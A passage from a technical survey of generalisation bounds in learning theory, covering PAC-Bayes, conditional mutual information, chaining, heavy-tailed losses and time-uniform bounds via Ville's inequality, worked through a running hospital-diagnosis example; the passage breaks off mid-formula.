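| β | Limit on KL(P‖Q*) in nats | Limit on the posterior-average gap | Maurer's limit for one drawn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 0.070 | 0.11 |
| 2,870 | 524 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 5,390 | 0.52 | 1.01 |

For comparison, a bound from *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives 0.10 at β = 100, partly because its ln(1/δ) is not under a square root. Maurer also proves a version that is tighter when the drawn model makes few training errors. At β = 100 and a training error of 2%, it lowers the limit from 0.022 to 0.0077.

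The base distribution Q₀ does not appear in any of these limits, but it affects how large β needs to be. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* points out that if Q₀ already puts high probability on good models, a small β is enough to reach a low training loss.

These limits depend only on β, n and δ, so they are available in advance but loose. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* argues that such a limit has to cover every data distribution, including one on which the posterior overfits badly. It must therefore be loose on easier data with the same β. In the running example, λ = 2,870 was best for a KL term of 100 nats. With β set to that value, the limit available beforehand is 0.16, while an analyst who observes 100 nats relative to Q₀ gets 0.072 from the fixed-λ bound. Maurer considers the method unlikely to work for β above n without very strong assumptions.

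### Localised priors

Q* is a localised prior, which concentrates on good models before any data arrive. Such a prior can remove a factor of ln n. Suppose the posterior for one parameter is a Gaussian of width 1/√n. With a standard Gaussian prior that has the same centre, the KL term is about ln √n − ½, or 4.1 nats at n = 10,000. With a prior of width 1/√n centred at the best value, the KL term is half the squared distance between the centres, in units of 1/√n. This averages half a nat if the posterior's centre varies by about 1/√n from sample to sample. For 25 parameters, the totals are 103 and 12.5 nats.

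In *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, Khribch and Alquier (2026) prove results of this kind on average and with high probability. They bound the distance between the true and fitted distributions rather than the generalisation gap. For logistic regression with d parameters, a localised prior gives an error bound of order d/n, whereas an earlier analysis with a fixed prior gave d ln(nd)/n.

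Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, keep the fixed base distribution and bound the training loss and the KL term together. For a Gibbs posterior, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is an equality:

β · E_P[training loss] + KL(P‖Q₀) = −ln E_Q₀[e^(−β × training loss)].

The right-hand side depends on how much weight Q₀ gives to models with a low loss. If β is proportional to n and each loss is measured relative to that of the best model, the right-hand side grows like (d/2) ln n in a regular model with d parameters. In an overparameterised model, many changes to the parameters leave the predictions the same, and the coefficient of ln n can be far below d/2. Wang and Yang work out such coefficients for matrix completion and for neural networks, where counting parameters would give a much larger penalty.

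## Check which refinements of the average bound survive the conversion

Since 2017, theorists have tightened Xu and Raginsky's average bound in several ways. Some of these improvements also hold with high probability for a single training sample, with an added log(1/δ) term. Others hold only on average, and a counterexample rules out any high-probability version of one of them.

### Individual examples

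In 2020, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli replaced the information about the whole sample with the information about each example Zᵢ:

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)).

The average gap is a mean of n expectations, one per example, so the comparison with an independent model can be made separately for each example. When the examples are independent, the n terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S), so the per-example bound is never larger than the original.

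The bound based on I(W;Zᵢ) can also be finite when the one based on I(W;S) is infinite. Suppose the hospital sets its threshold to the mean marker level of its n = 10,000 patients, and the levels are Gaussian. I(W;S) is then infinite, but each patient accounts for 1/n of the variance of the mean, so I(W;Zᵢ) = ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or about 0.00005 nats. The average gap is therefore at most 0.005.

*Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* gives a counterexample to any high-probability version of a sample-wise bound. Each training example is a binary string of length d, with all strings equally likely, and the sample size n is a power of two. A model is a partition of all 2ᵈ strings into groups of n. If the sample has no repeats, the algorithm picks at random among the partitions that have the sample as one of their groups. If it has repeats, which is rare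 for long strings, the algorithm picks at random among all partitions. The loss on a string is 1 if its group contains an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise.

Every division contains each string exactly once, so by symmetry a single training example gives no information about the chosen division. All the terms I(W;Zᵢ) are zero, and so is the average gap. But the training examples all share one group, so the training loss is 0 on about half of all samples and 1 on the rest. The other groups are odd about half the time, so the loss on new strings is close to ½. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least ¼ with probability at least ½. With longer strings, the size of the gap approaches ½ on nearly every sample.

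A bound that uses only I(W;Zᵢ) would have to give this algorithm the same limit as an algorithm that ignores its data, which is 0.014 for n = 8,192 and δ = 0.05. Other measures of dependence on one example, such as Rényi divergences or maximal leakage, are also zero here. Using the binary KL to compare the losses doesn't help either, because a training loss of 0 or 1 is far from ½ by any sensible comparison.

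The counterexample is consistent with bounds that use the whole sample. On almost every sample the KL term is at least n − 1 nats, so the squared-gap bound allows a gap of 0.71.

The construction also requires the training loss to often exceed the loss on new data, which is rare in practice. If the training loss never exceeds the loss on new data, the gap is never negative, so its average absolute value equals its average and Markov's inequality applies. For the mean-threshold algorithm, this would bound the gap by 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 at 95% confidence, still with a factor of 1/δ.

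### Pairs of examples

Two training examples are enough to detect the dependence in the counterexample, because they always fall in the same group. The same paper proves that, for losses between 0 and 1,

E[gap²] ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠k} √(2 I(W;Zᵢ,Z_k)).

We can see why by writing the gap as an average of n centred losses and expanding its square. The n squares contribute at most 1/n in total. Each remaining term is a product of the centred losses on two different examples, and its mean would be zero if the model were independent of both. The square root limits the effect of the model's dependence on them.

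Markov's inequality then bounds the gap for a single draw by √(E[gap²]/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For the mean-threshold algorithm, the information in a pair is about 0.0001 nats and the mean squared gap is at most 0.0142. The average gap is at most 0.005, but the single-draw bound is 0.53 at δ = 0.05 and exceeds 1 once δ falls below 0.0142. Versions with larger subsets exist, but the one that uses all n examples is weaker than earlier bounds on the squared gap.

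### A known set of 2n examples

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, dealt with infinite mutual information in another way. They arranged 2n independent examples in n pairs and used a fair coin flip for each pair to decide which example goes into the training sample. The other n examples are often called the ghost sample. If U is the list of flips, the conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much someone who already knows all 2n examples learns about U from the model.

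Since U consists of n fair coin flips, the CMI is at most n ln 2 nats. Publishing one training example with a continuous marker level costs infinitely many nats of ordinary mutual information, but only one bit of CMI. The CMI is also never larger than I(W;S). Steinke and Zakynthinou's average bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

|E[gap]| ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

At 100 nats and n = 10,000, the CMI bound is 0.141, twice the original bound for the same amount of information. It is larger because the proof uses the difference between two losses, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so has σ = 1 instead of ½. The CMI bound is tighter only if the CMI is less than a quarter of the mutual information.

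This easily holds for a hospital whose threshold always equals one of the marker levels in its sample. Given the 2n levels, the threshold can take at most 2n values. With a uniform prior over them, the KL term is at most ln 20,000 = 9.9 nats on every sample, so the average gap is at most 0.045. Learning theorists call an algorithm whose output depends on only k of its examples a compression scheme of size k, and by the same argument its KL term is at most k ln(2n) nats.

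Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the mean squared gap by (3 CMI + 2)/n. By Markov's inequality,

P(|gap| ≥ ε) ≤ (3 CMI + 2)/(ε²n).

This is not a high-probability bound, since the limit grows as 1/√δ. For the hospital's threshold, the limit is 0.25 at δ = 0.05 and 56 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A bound that depends only on the CMI cannot do fundamentally better, because the subset construction has low mutual information and therefore low CMI.

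### The PAC-Bayes version

As before, keeping the KL term for the actual sample removes the factor of 1/δ. The prior may now depend on all 2n examples, but not on the coin flips.

Fix the 2n examples and a model w. For each pair, subtract the loss on the training example from the loss on the unused one. Reversing the coin flip reverses the sign of this difference, so it has mean zero over the flips and lies between −1 and 1. The average D of the n differences satisfies the same squared-gap inequality as before, with σ = 1:

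E_U[exp((n − 1)D²/2)] ≤ √n.

This holds for every model, so it holds on average over the prior. Markov's inequality, a change of measure and Jensen's inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ over the 2n examples and the flips,

|E_P[unused loss − training loss]| ≤ √((2/(n − 1)) · (KL + ln(√n/δ))).

Here KL measures the divergence of the posterior from the prior that depends on the 2n examples. Hellström and Durisi published this bound in 2020 with ln(1/δ), using the invalid discriminant argument described earlier. Their later bound, in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, has ln(√n/δ) instead.

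So far the bound covers only the difference between two sets of n patients. The algorithm never saw the unused half, so Hoeffding's inequality controls the distance from the unused loss to the loss on new data. Giving each event a failure probability of δ/2 yields

|E_P[gap]| ≤ √((2/(n − 1)) · (KL + ln(2√n/δ))) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

The second term doesn't contain the KL term. At 100 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms sum to 0.147 + 0.015 = 0.162. The limit for the hospital's threshold, with 9.9 nats, is 0.075, and it rises only to 0.104 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

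A single-draw version replaces the KL term with the information density. The best prior is the average of the posteriors over all 2ⁿ possible lists of flips. Each posterior has weight 2⁻ⁿ in this average, so the density never exceeds n ln 2. It is therefore finite even for deterministic algorithms with continuous outputs, whose densities were infinite under an ordinary prior.

Computing this prior exactly would require 2ⁿ training runs. Someone who had the n unused examples could use them as a test set and estimate the loss on new data to within 0.014 without any KL term. The conditional bound is therefore most useful when we can prove a limit on the KL term for every possible set of 2n examples, as in the threshold example.

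### Losses in place of models

The proof uses the model only through its losses on the 2n examples. Hellström and Durisi's later paper therefore replaces the model with the list of these losses, which gives the "evaluated" CMI. This can only lower the KL term, because the losses are a function of the model and the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training loss ‖ average of training and unused loss) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

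The losses on the left-hand side are averages over the algorithm's randomness. If the training loss is 0.02 and the KL term is 100 nats, the average of the training loss and the loss on the unused examples is at most 0.048, so the loss on the unused examples is at most 0.076. The square-root bound limits that same loss to 0.167.

Counting the possible loss patterns bounds the KL term in advance. Suppose a deterministic algorithm can produce at most M patterns on a given set of 2n examples. Patterns with probability below δ/M have a total probability of at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the KL term is at most ln M + ln(1/δ). Hellström and Durisi apply this to classes of finite Natarajan dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, and the Natarajan dimension extends it to more than two labels. With ten labels, a Natarajan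 dimension of 10 and n = 10,000, ln M is at most 124 nats.

Their tightest bounds use one coin flip at a time and hold only on average. If the training loss is always zero, one such bound says that the average loss on new data is at most Σᵢ I(losses on pair i; Uᵢ | all 2n examples)/(n ln 2). Each term is comparatively easy to estimate because it involves one coin flip and two losses. In experiments with image classifiers, these average bounds were numerically accurate even for deterministic training, for which bounds based on the network's weights were vacuous.

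The divided-strings example rules out high-probability versions of these single-flip bounds. Neither one pair of strings nor its losses show which string was in the training sample. But if the observer knows all 2n strings and the whole model, only the true selection is likely to form a group. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* uses this information to bound the mean squared gap through single flips, which gives a tail bound with a factor of 1/δ. If the bound uses losses instead of the model, it needs at least two flips at a time.

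### Fast rates

When the training error stays well above zero, the bounds so far fall no faster than 1/√n. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* proves faster rates under a Bernstein condition. Let the excess loss of a model be its loss minus the loss of the best model in the class. The condition requires constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1 such that, for every model,

E[(excess loss)²] ≤ B · (E[excess loss])^β.

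Suppose a fixed threshold separates the ill from the healthy perfectly, but 10% of diagnoses are wrong at random. On a patient whom another threshold classifies differently, the excess loss has mean 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its square is always 1. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

For an algorithm that minimises the training error, the average bound with β = 1 is

E[gap] ≤ 4 CMI/(nη), where η is the smaller of ¼ and 1/(7.2B).

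Here η is 0.111. The VC dimension of thresholds is 1, and for a suitable algorithm the CMI is at most ln(2n). The limit is 0.036 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.045 from the square-root bound. At n = 1,000,000 it is 0.0005, compared with 0.0054.

The paper proves an exponential stochastic inequality, so a high-probability version follows:

E_P[gap] ≤ 8(KL + ln(⌈log₂ √n⌉ + 2))/(nη) + η/(4√n) + 24 ln(1/δ)/(η√n),

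where KL is now an average over the unused half. The KL term keeps its rate of 1/n, but the other terms fall only as 1/√n. No proof can avoid this, because even a model fixed in advance has a training loss that fluctuates by about 1/√n. These fluctuations cancel in the average bound.

The separation helps when the KL term grows with the sample size. If the KL term grows as √n, a square-root bound falls as n^(−1/4), while this bound falls as n^(−1/2). But the constants are large. In the threshold example with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.087 and the last is 6.5. The last term doesn't fall to 0.1 until n reaches about 42 million.

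### Chaining

Mutual information treats two almost identical models as entirely different outputs. Asadi, Abbe and Verdú (2018), in *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds*, used the fact that similar models have similar gaps. Let the distance between two models be the largest difference between their losses on any example, divided by √n. For each k, divide the models into cells of radius at most 2⁻ᵏ, with each division refining the one before, and let [W]ₖ be the cell that contains W. Then

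E[gap] ≤ 3√2 Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ √I([W]ₖ;S).

The information grows as the cells shrink, but its weight in the sum falls, so the sum can be finite even when I(W;S) is infinite. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm chooses a direction in a plane, and the value of a direction is the component of a random Gaussian vector along it. The algorithm picks the best direction with probability ε and a uniformly random one otherwise. For ε = 0.01, the true mean value of the chosen direction is 0.0125. The mutual information bound is infinite. Classical chaining, which does not depend on the algorithm, gives 19, and the combined bound gives 0.24.

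Asadi and colleagues bound only the gap's average value and average size. They note that two earlier papers had combined PAC-Bayes bounds with a related form of chaining to get high-probability results, using an auxiliary sample.

A direct conversion is also possible. Choose a centre for each cell. The centre of a level-k cell is at most 3 · 2⁻ᵏ from the centre of the larger cell around it, so the difference between their gaps is sub-Gaussian with that parameter. Applying the squared-gap argument with t = ½ at every level, with failure probabilities δₖ that add up to δ/2, gives

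|E_P[gap]| ≤ √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + Σₖ 6 · 2⁻ᵏ √(KLₖ + ln(√2/δₖ)).

The first term covers the centre of the largest cell, a model fixed in advance. KLₖ compares the posterior and prior probabilities of the level-k cells on the observed sample. If δₖ halves from one level to the next, the logarithms grow linearly with k, so the factors 2⁻ᵏ keep their total contribution finite. The bound depends logarithmically on 1/δ, but the analyst must control a KL term at every level.

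### Conditional bounds from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have constructed convex optimisation problems in which even the CMI is so large that its bound does not shrink as n grows, although the generalisation gap does. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, project the model onto a random low-dimensional subspace and round the result. They use the CMI of this compressed model and add an allowance for the difference between the original and compressed models' gaps. Their bound falls as 1/√n on those problems.

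Their main theorem covers only the expected gap. The allowance also limits the difference between the two models' gaps only on average, so the compressed model could generalise well on a sample where the original fails. A high-probability version would need to control this difference on nearly every sample.

In *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) choose the n training examples from a set of n + m. Their framework includes earlier bounds with m = 1, and its bounds approach those based on ordinary mutual information as m tends to infinity. With m = 1 there are only n + 1 possible selections, instead of 2ⁿ.

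These results also concern only the expected gap, and the usual conversion fails when m is small. Going from the unused examples to new patients adds √(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) to the bound, which is 0.047 for m = 1,000 but 1.48 for m = 1. Lu and colleagues also give a loss-based bound that can equal the expected gap exactly. In the example of the divided strings, such an exact bound would be zero, although the gap on nearly every sample is close to ½ in size.

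### Which refinements carry over

| Refinement | Average bound | High-probability bound | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual examples | mean of √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)) | impossible in these terms alone | the model can be independent of each example but not of the sample |
| Pairs of examples | mean squared gap, from I(W;Zᵢ,Z_k) | none known; Markov's inequality gives 1/δ | the bound controls only the second moment |
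| CMI | √(2 CMI/n) | yes, with the KL term for the sample and ln(√n/δ) | the unused half needs its own share of δ; the CMI alone gives 1/δ |
| Losses in place of models | the same, with less information | yes, with the KL term for all 2n losses | single-flip versions hold only on average |
| Fast rates (β = 1) | 4 CMI/(nη) | yes, with log(1/δ) | a 1/√n term remains, and the constants are large |
| Chaining | 3√2 Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ √I([W]ₖ;S) | yes, with a KL term at each level | every level needs a KL term and a share of δ |
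| Projection and rounding | CMI of the compressed model, plus an allowance | not in the main theorem | the allowance holds only on average |
| Leaving out m examples | CMI of the selection | not covered | a few unused examples do not estimate the loss on new data |

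## Handle unbounded losses and data that keep arriving

The logarithmic bounds in the previous sections assume that a fixed model's gap has a finite exponential moment and that the analyst chose the sample size in advance. Losses between 0 and 1 always satisfy the moment condition, but losses with no upper limit may not. Suppose the hospital forecasts the cost of each patient's treatment, and the loss is the absolute error in euros. A few patients may cost millions, and the expectation of e^(λ × loss) may then be infinite for every λ > 0. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of the lognormal distribution, which has finite moments of every order but no finite exponential moment for any λ > 0.

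### One very expensive patient

If a single forecasting formula is fixed in advance and its loss has a standard deviation s of €5,000, applying Markov's inequality to the squared gap limits the gap to s/√(nδ). For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this limit is €224. If the loss were sub-Gaussian with σ = €5,000, the limit would be €136. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the two limits are €50,000 and €269.

The variance alone cannot give a much better limit. Suppose the forecast is exact except for one patient in 200,000, for whom it is wrong by €2.24 million. The loss then has a standard deviation of €5,000 and a mean of €11. With probability just under 0.05, the sample contains such a patient, and the training loss is at least €224, which exceeds the mean loss by at least €212. Rarer and larger errors produce the same effect at smaller δ.

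### The Hölder bound

*Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data* (Alquier and Guedj, 2016) extends this argument to posteriors. The proof uses a number q > 1 chosen before seeing the sample, p = q/(q − 1), and M_q, the average of |gap|^q over samples and over models drawn from the prior. It has three steps.

1. Write the posterior average as a prior average: E_P|gap| = E_Q[|gap| · P/Q].

2. Separate the two factors with Hölder's inequality: E_P|gap| ≤ (E_Q|gap|^q)^(1/q) · (E_Q[(P/Q)^p])^(1/p). Only the last factor depends on the posterior.

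3. Apply Markov's inequality to E_Q|gap|^q, which is at most M_q/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

For all posteriors at once, this gives

|E_P[gap]| ≤ (M_q/δ)^(1/q) · (E_Q[(P/Q)^p])^(1/p).

As in the exponential proof, Markov's inequality introduces a factor of 1/δ. This proof then takes a qth root instead of a logarithm, so the factor becomes δ^(−1/q).

For q = 2 and independent patients, M₂ is s²/n, where s² is now the variance of the loss, averaged over the prior. With four forecasting formulas, a uniform prior, and a posterior that puts probability 0.7 on one formula and 0.1 on each of the others, E_P[(Q/P)²] is 2.08. The limit is then €322 at δ = 0.05 and about €72,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

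Moving away from the prior also increases the bound faster than logarithmically, because the bound's last factor is e^(D_p/q), where D_p is the Rényi divergence of order p. With q = 2 and a divergence of 100 nats, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

Alquier and Guedj also consider a posterior restricted to models whose training loss is within γ of the best, when the prior gives these models a probability of at least γ^d. Their printed rate omits an exponent of 1/q. With that exponent restored and q = 2, the best γ gives a bound that falls as n^(−1/(d+2)). For d = 10, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many patients.

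If the loss has higher moments, a larger q weakens the dependence on δ. For sub-Gaussian losses and a list of K models, Alquier and Guedj choose q = 2 ln(2K/δ) and recover a logarithm:

gap of the selected model ≤ √(2eσ² ln(2K/δ)/n).

This exceeds the union bound by a factor of √e, or 1.65.

### Sub-exponential losses

Between sub-Gaussian losses and losses with only a few finite moments, there are losses whose exponential moment exists for some values of λ. Write μ for a fixed model's loss on new data, and suppose that

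ln E[exp(β(μ − ℓ))] ≤ ψ(β) for 0 ≤ β < b.

The left-hand side is the cumulant generating function of −ℓ. It has this sign because an upper limit on the gap must rule out training losses that are too low. With β = λ/n, the five-step proof gives

E_P[gap] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(βn) + ψ(β)/β.

A loss is sub-exponential with parameters σ and c if the sub-Gaussian condition holds for |β| ≤ 1/c. Let y be (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/n. If y is at most σ²/(2c²), the β that minimises the bound is allowed, and the bound is √(2σ²y), as for a sub-Gaussian loss. For larger y, the bound is cy + σ²/(2c), which grows linearly with the KL term and with ln(1/δ).

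A slightly different condition has ψ(β) = β²σ²/(2(1 − cβ)), which gives the limit √(2σ²y) + cy. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) derive this ψ in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* from Bernstein's condition, which limits the kth central moment to ½σ²k!c^(k−2). The best β still depends on the sample, so the analyst must guess it or use intervals of the KL term. The intervals add 10.2 nats at n = 10,000. With that addition, σ = c = €5,000, a KL term of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the limit is €809, including €57 from the linear term.

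### When a second moment is enough

In the example of the expensive patient, the training loss was too high. An upper limit on the loss on new data only has to guard against training losses that are too low. For nonnegative losses, a second moment is enough for this, because e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0. Setting x = βℓ and taking expectations gives

E[exp(β(μ − ℓ))] ≤ exp(β²m/2),

where m is an upper limit on E[ℓ²]. The bound is therefore

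E_P[gap] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(βn) + βm/2.

Chugg and colleagues prove a version of this bound that also covers dependent data. If the forecasting error has a mean of €3,000 and a standard deviation of €5,000, m is 34 million. For a KL divergence of 100 nats and a well-chosen β, the limit is €837 at δ = 0.05 and €880 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The main difficulty is that the analyst must know m but cannot verify it from a sample without further assumptions.

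Truncation, which Alquier proposed in 2006, gives a weaker result when combined with a square-root bound. It splits the loss into min(ℓ, a), which lies between 0 and a, and the excess over a, whose mean is at most m/(4a). Adding the limits for the two parts and choosing the best a gives €1,562 in the same example, and this total falls only as n^(−1/4).

If losses can be negative, or if the analyst also wants a lower limit, the inequality e^(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3 holds for every real x. Putting x = β(μ − ℓ) yields

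E[exp(β(μ − ℓ) − β²(μ − ℓ)²/6 − β²V/3)] ≤ 1,

where V is the variance of the loss. The bound is called self-normalised because the squared deviation of the observed loss appears in the exponent and offsets an extreme value. Haddouche and Guedj used this idea in *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales* (2022). The PAC-Bayes bound becomes

E_P[gap] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(βn) + (β/6) · E_P[mean of (μ − ℓᵢ)² over the sample + 2V].

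When a sample contains one €2.24 million patient, the observed mean square is at least about 20 times the variance, so the limit rises. It stays small on samples without such a patient.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove β from a similar bound by dividing up the possible values of the KL term and the second moments. This adds ln(2en(n + 1)² ln(en)), or 31.6 nats at n = 10,000. Their theorem depends on the unit of loss, because it adds 1 to a sum of squared losses and gives no useful limit when that sum times the KL term exceeds n. In our example, a unit of €2,000 gives a limit of €975 if the observed mean square equals m, but a unit of €1 gives no useful limit.

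Some losses do not have a finite variance. Aminian's *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses* assumes only a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1, and obtains a rate of n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is n^(−1/3) at ε = ½. The argument above gives the same rate for nonnegative losses if we use e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^(1+ε).

Another option is to replace the training loss with an estimate that outliers affect less. Median-of-means splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of their average losses. Each block average is within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean with probability at least ¾, and the median can be further away only if at least half the block averages are. For a formula fixed in advance, 111 blocks of 90 patients give an error bound of €1,054 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with €50,000 for the ordinary average. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019)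 derives PAC-Bayes bounds using a robust estimate, assuming finite second and third moments. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues caution that one term in these bounds may grow with n.

The table lists the rates for a fixed divergence from the prior.

| Assumption on the loss | Direction of the limit | Dependence on δ | Rate in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | both | ln(1/δ) | n^(−1/2) |
| Sub-exponential | both | ln(1/δ) | n^(−1/2) |
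| Nonnegative, known limit on the second moment | upper | ln(1/δ) | n^(−1/2) |
| Finite variance, self-normalised bound | both | ln(1/δ), with observed squares in the bound | n^(−1/2) |
| Finite moment of order q ≥ 2, Hölder bound | both | δ^(−1/q) | n^(−1/2) |
| Nonnegative, known limit on the moment of order 1 + ε | upper | ln(1/δ) | n^(−ε/(1+ε)) |

### Checking the bound every evening

Suppose the hospital recomputes its bound every evening as new patients arrive, and stops recruiting when the bound falls below a target. Each evening's bound fails with probability at most 5%, but it may fail on different sequences of patients on different evenings. The stopping rule also favours evenings when the training loss happens to be too low.

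If the hospital continues for long enough, the bound is certain to fail, even for a fixed model. Suppose the model misclassifies half of all patients. By the law of the iterated logarithm, its gap exceeds √(c · ln ln n/(2n)) at infinitely many sample sizes n, for any c below 1. The limit for a single sample size is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), so the gap will eventually exceed it, however small δ is. This can take a very long time, since at δ = 0.05, ln ln n exceeds ln(1/δ) only after about 500 million patients. Even so, the hospital can no longer rely on the stated 95%.

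### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random variables whose expected next value, given everything observed so far, is at most the current value. For a nonnegative supermartingale M₁, M₂, … with E[M₁] ≤ 1, Ville's inequality gives

P(M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single t. Ville's inequality holds because freezing the sequence when it first reaches 1/δ cannot push its expected value above 1, so the sequence reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. In the earlier betting argument, a gambler in a fair game therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20.

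The exponential moment of a fixed model already has this structure. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, let

M_t(w) = exp(β · Σᵢ≤t (μ_w − ℓ(w, Zᵢ)) − tβ²σ²/2).

Each new patient multiplies M_t(w) by a factor whose expected value is at most 1.

### The recipe, step by step

Chugg and colleagues turn this into a general method.

1. For each fixed model, find a nonnegative supermartingale whose logarithm is large when the gap is large. Its expected starting value must be at most 1.

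2. Average it over the prior. The result is still a supermartingale, provided that the prior does not depend on the data.

3. Change measure at every sample size. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows that, for every posterior P, E_P[ln M_t(w)] − KL(P‖Q) is at most the logarithm of the average from step 2.

4. Apply Ville's inequality to that average and take logarithms.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for all sample sizes t and all posteriors P,

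E_P[ln M_t(w)] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ).

The hospital may update its posterior after every patient and stop whenever it likes. For sub-Gaussian losses, the bound reads

E_P[gap_t] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(βt) + βσ²/2.

At t = n with β = λ/n, this is exactly the fixed-λ bound. Making the bound hold at all other sample sizes as well does not increase the ln(1/δ) term, but the bound is tight only near the sample size for which the analyst tuned β.

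Averaging the supermartingale over β as well keeps the limit close to the best one over a wide range. If β has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v, the recipe gives

|E_P[gap_t]| ≤ (1/t) · √(2(tσ² + 1/v) · (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(1 + vtσ²))).

The formula in the December 2023 version of the paper lacks the factor of 2 under the square root. Without that factor, the limit would be too small for a long list of models with independent gaps.

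Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that a union bound can make any bound hold at all sample sizes at once. This assigns a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²) to sample size n, which adds 2 ln(πn/√6), or 18.9 nats at n = 10,000. Chugg and colleagues consider such union bounds too loose. The table compares the methods for a loss between 0 and 1, a KL term of 100 nats at every sample size and δ = 0.05.

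| Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-λ bound, valid at one sample size | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Ville, β tuned for 10,000 | 0.395 | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| Ville, averaged over β with v = 1 | 0.230 | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| Squared-gap bound with a union bound over sample sizes | 0.246 | 0.080 | 0.026 |

The union bound raises the limit by roughly a tenth, which supports Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' view that Ville's inequality saves only a logarithmic term here. A hospital that checks its limit at ten scheduled times can divide δ by ten, which adds 2.3 nats.

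The recipe is harder to apply to the binary KL, because the binary KL is not a sum with one term per patient. Chugg and colleagues instead consider the sample sizes in decreasing order. The training loss on t patients is the average of the t training losses that each leave out one patient. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of the training loss is therefore at most the average of its values on those smaller samples. A reversed form of Ville's inequality then covers every sample size from a chosen n onwards. To cover every sample size from the first patient onwards, they use blocks that double in length. This adds 5.8 nats at n = 10,000 and replaces n by 8,192, the start of the current block. At a training error of 2%, the limit rises from 4.8% to 5.3%.

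For independent patients, the betting bound of Jang and colleagues avoids this penalty because it already holds at all sample sizes and implies a binary KL bound.

Chugg and colleagues leave open whether a finite moment of order between 1 and 2 is enough for a bound of this type. For upper bounds on the expected value of a nonnegative loss, the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^(1+ε), with 0 < ε < 1, gives a suitable supermartingale if the analyst knows an upper bound on the moment of order 1 + ε.

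### Patients who are not independent

The supermartingale proof works without independence, as long as each loss is sub-Gaussian given the earlier patients, which is always true of losses between 0 and 1. But the guarantee then applies to the average of the expected losses at each step, given what had happened up to that step. If an epidemic changes the mix of patients, this average may be a poor guide to next month's loss.

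Alquier and Guedj instead bound the long-run loss of a stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Their mixing coefficient α_j is the largest difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) for events A and B that concern patients j places apart. It ranges from 0 for independent patients to ¼. For losses between 0 and 1, M₂ is at most the sum of α_j over all integers j, divided by n. If α_j = ¼e^(−|j|/5), the sum is 2.5, ten times its largest value for independent patients. The bound on M₂ for 10,000 patients is then about the same as for 1,000 independent ones. Combining it with the Hölder bound gives a guarantee for time series, but this guarantee includes a factor of δ^(−1/2) and depends on coefficients that analysts rarely know.

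Banerjee and Alquier, in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, obtained a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ without mixing coefficients. They study regenerative processes, which restart at observable random times, such as when a queue empties, and so divide into independent cycles. If a cycle has length Δ and total loss L, and R is the long-run loss, then ΔR − L has mean zero and absolute value at most Δ. The proof builds an exponential supermartingale from these differences, one per cycle. It treats cycles longer than a chosen length u separately, because a cycle can be arbitrarily long.

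For a well-chosen λ and cycles that are short compared with n/λ, the main part of their PAC-Bayes limit is about

√(2 · Σⱼ Δⱼ² · (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)))/D,

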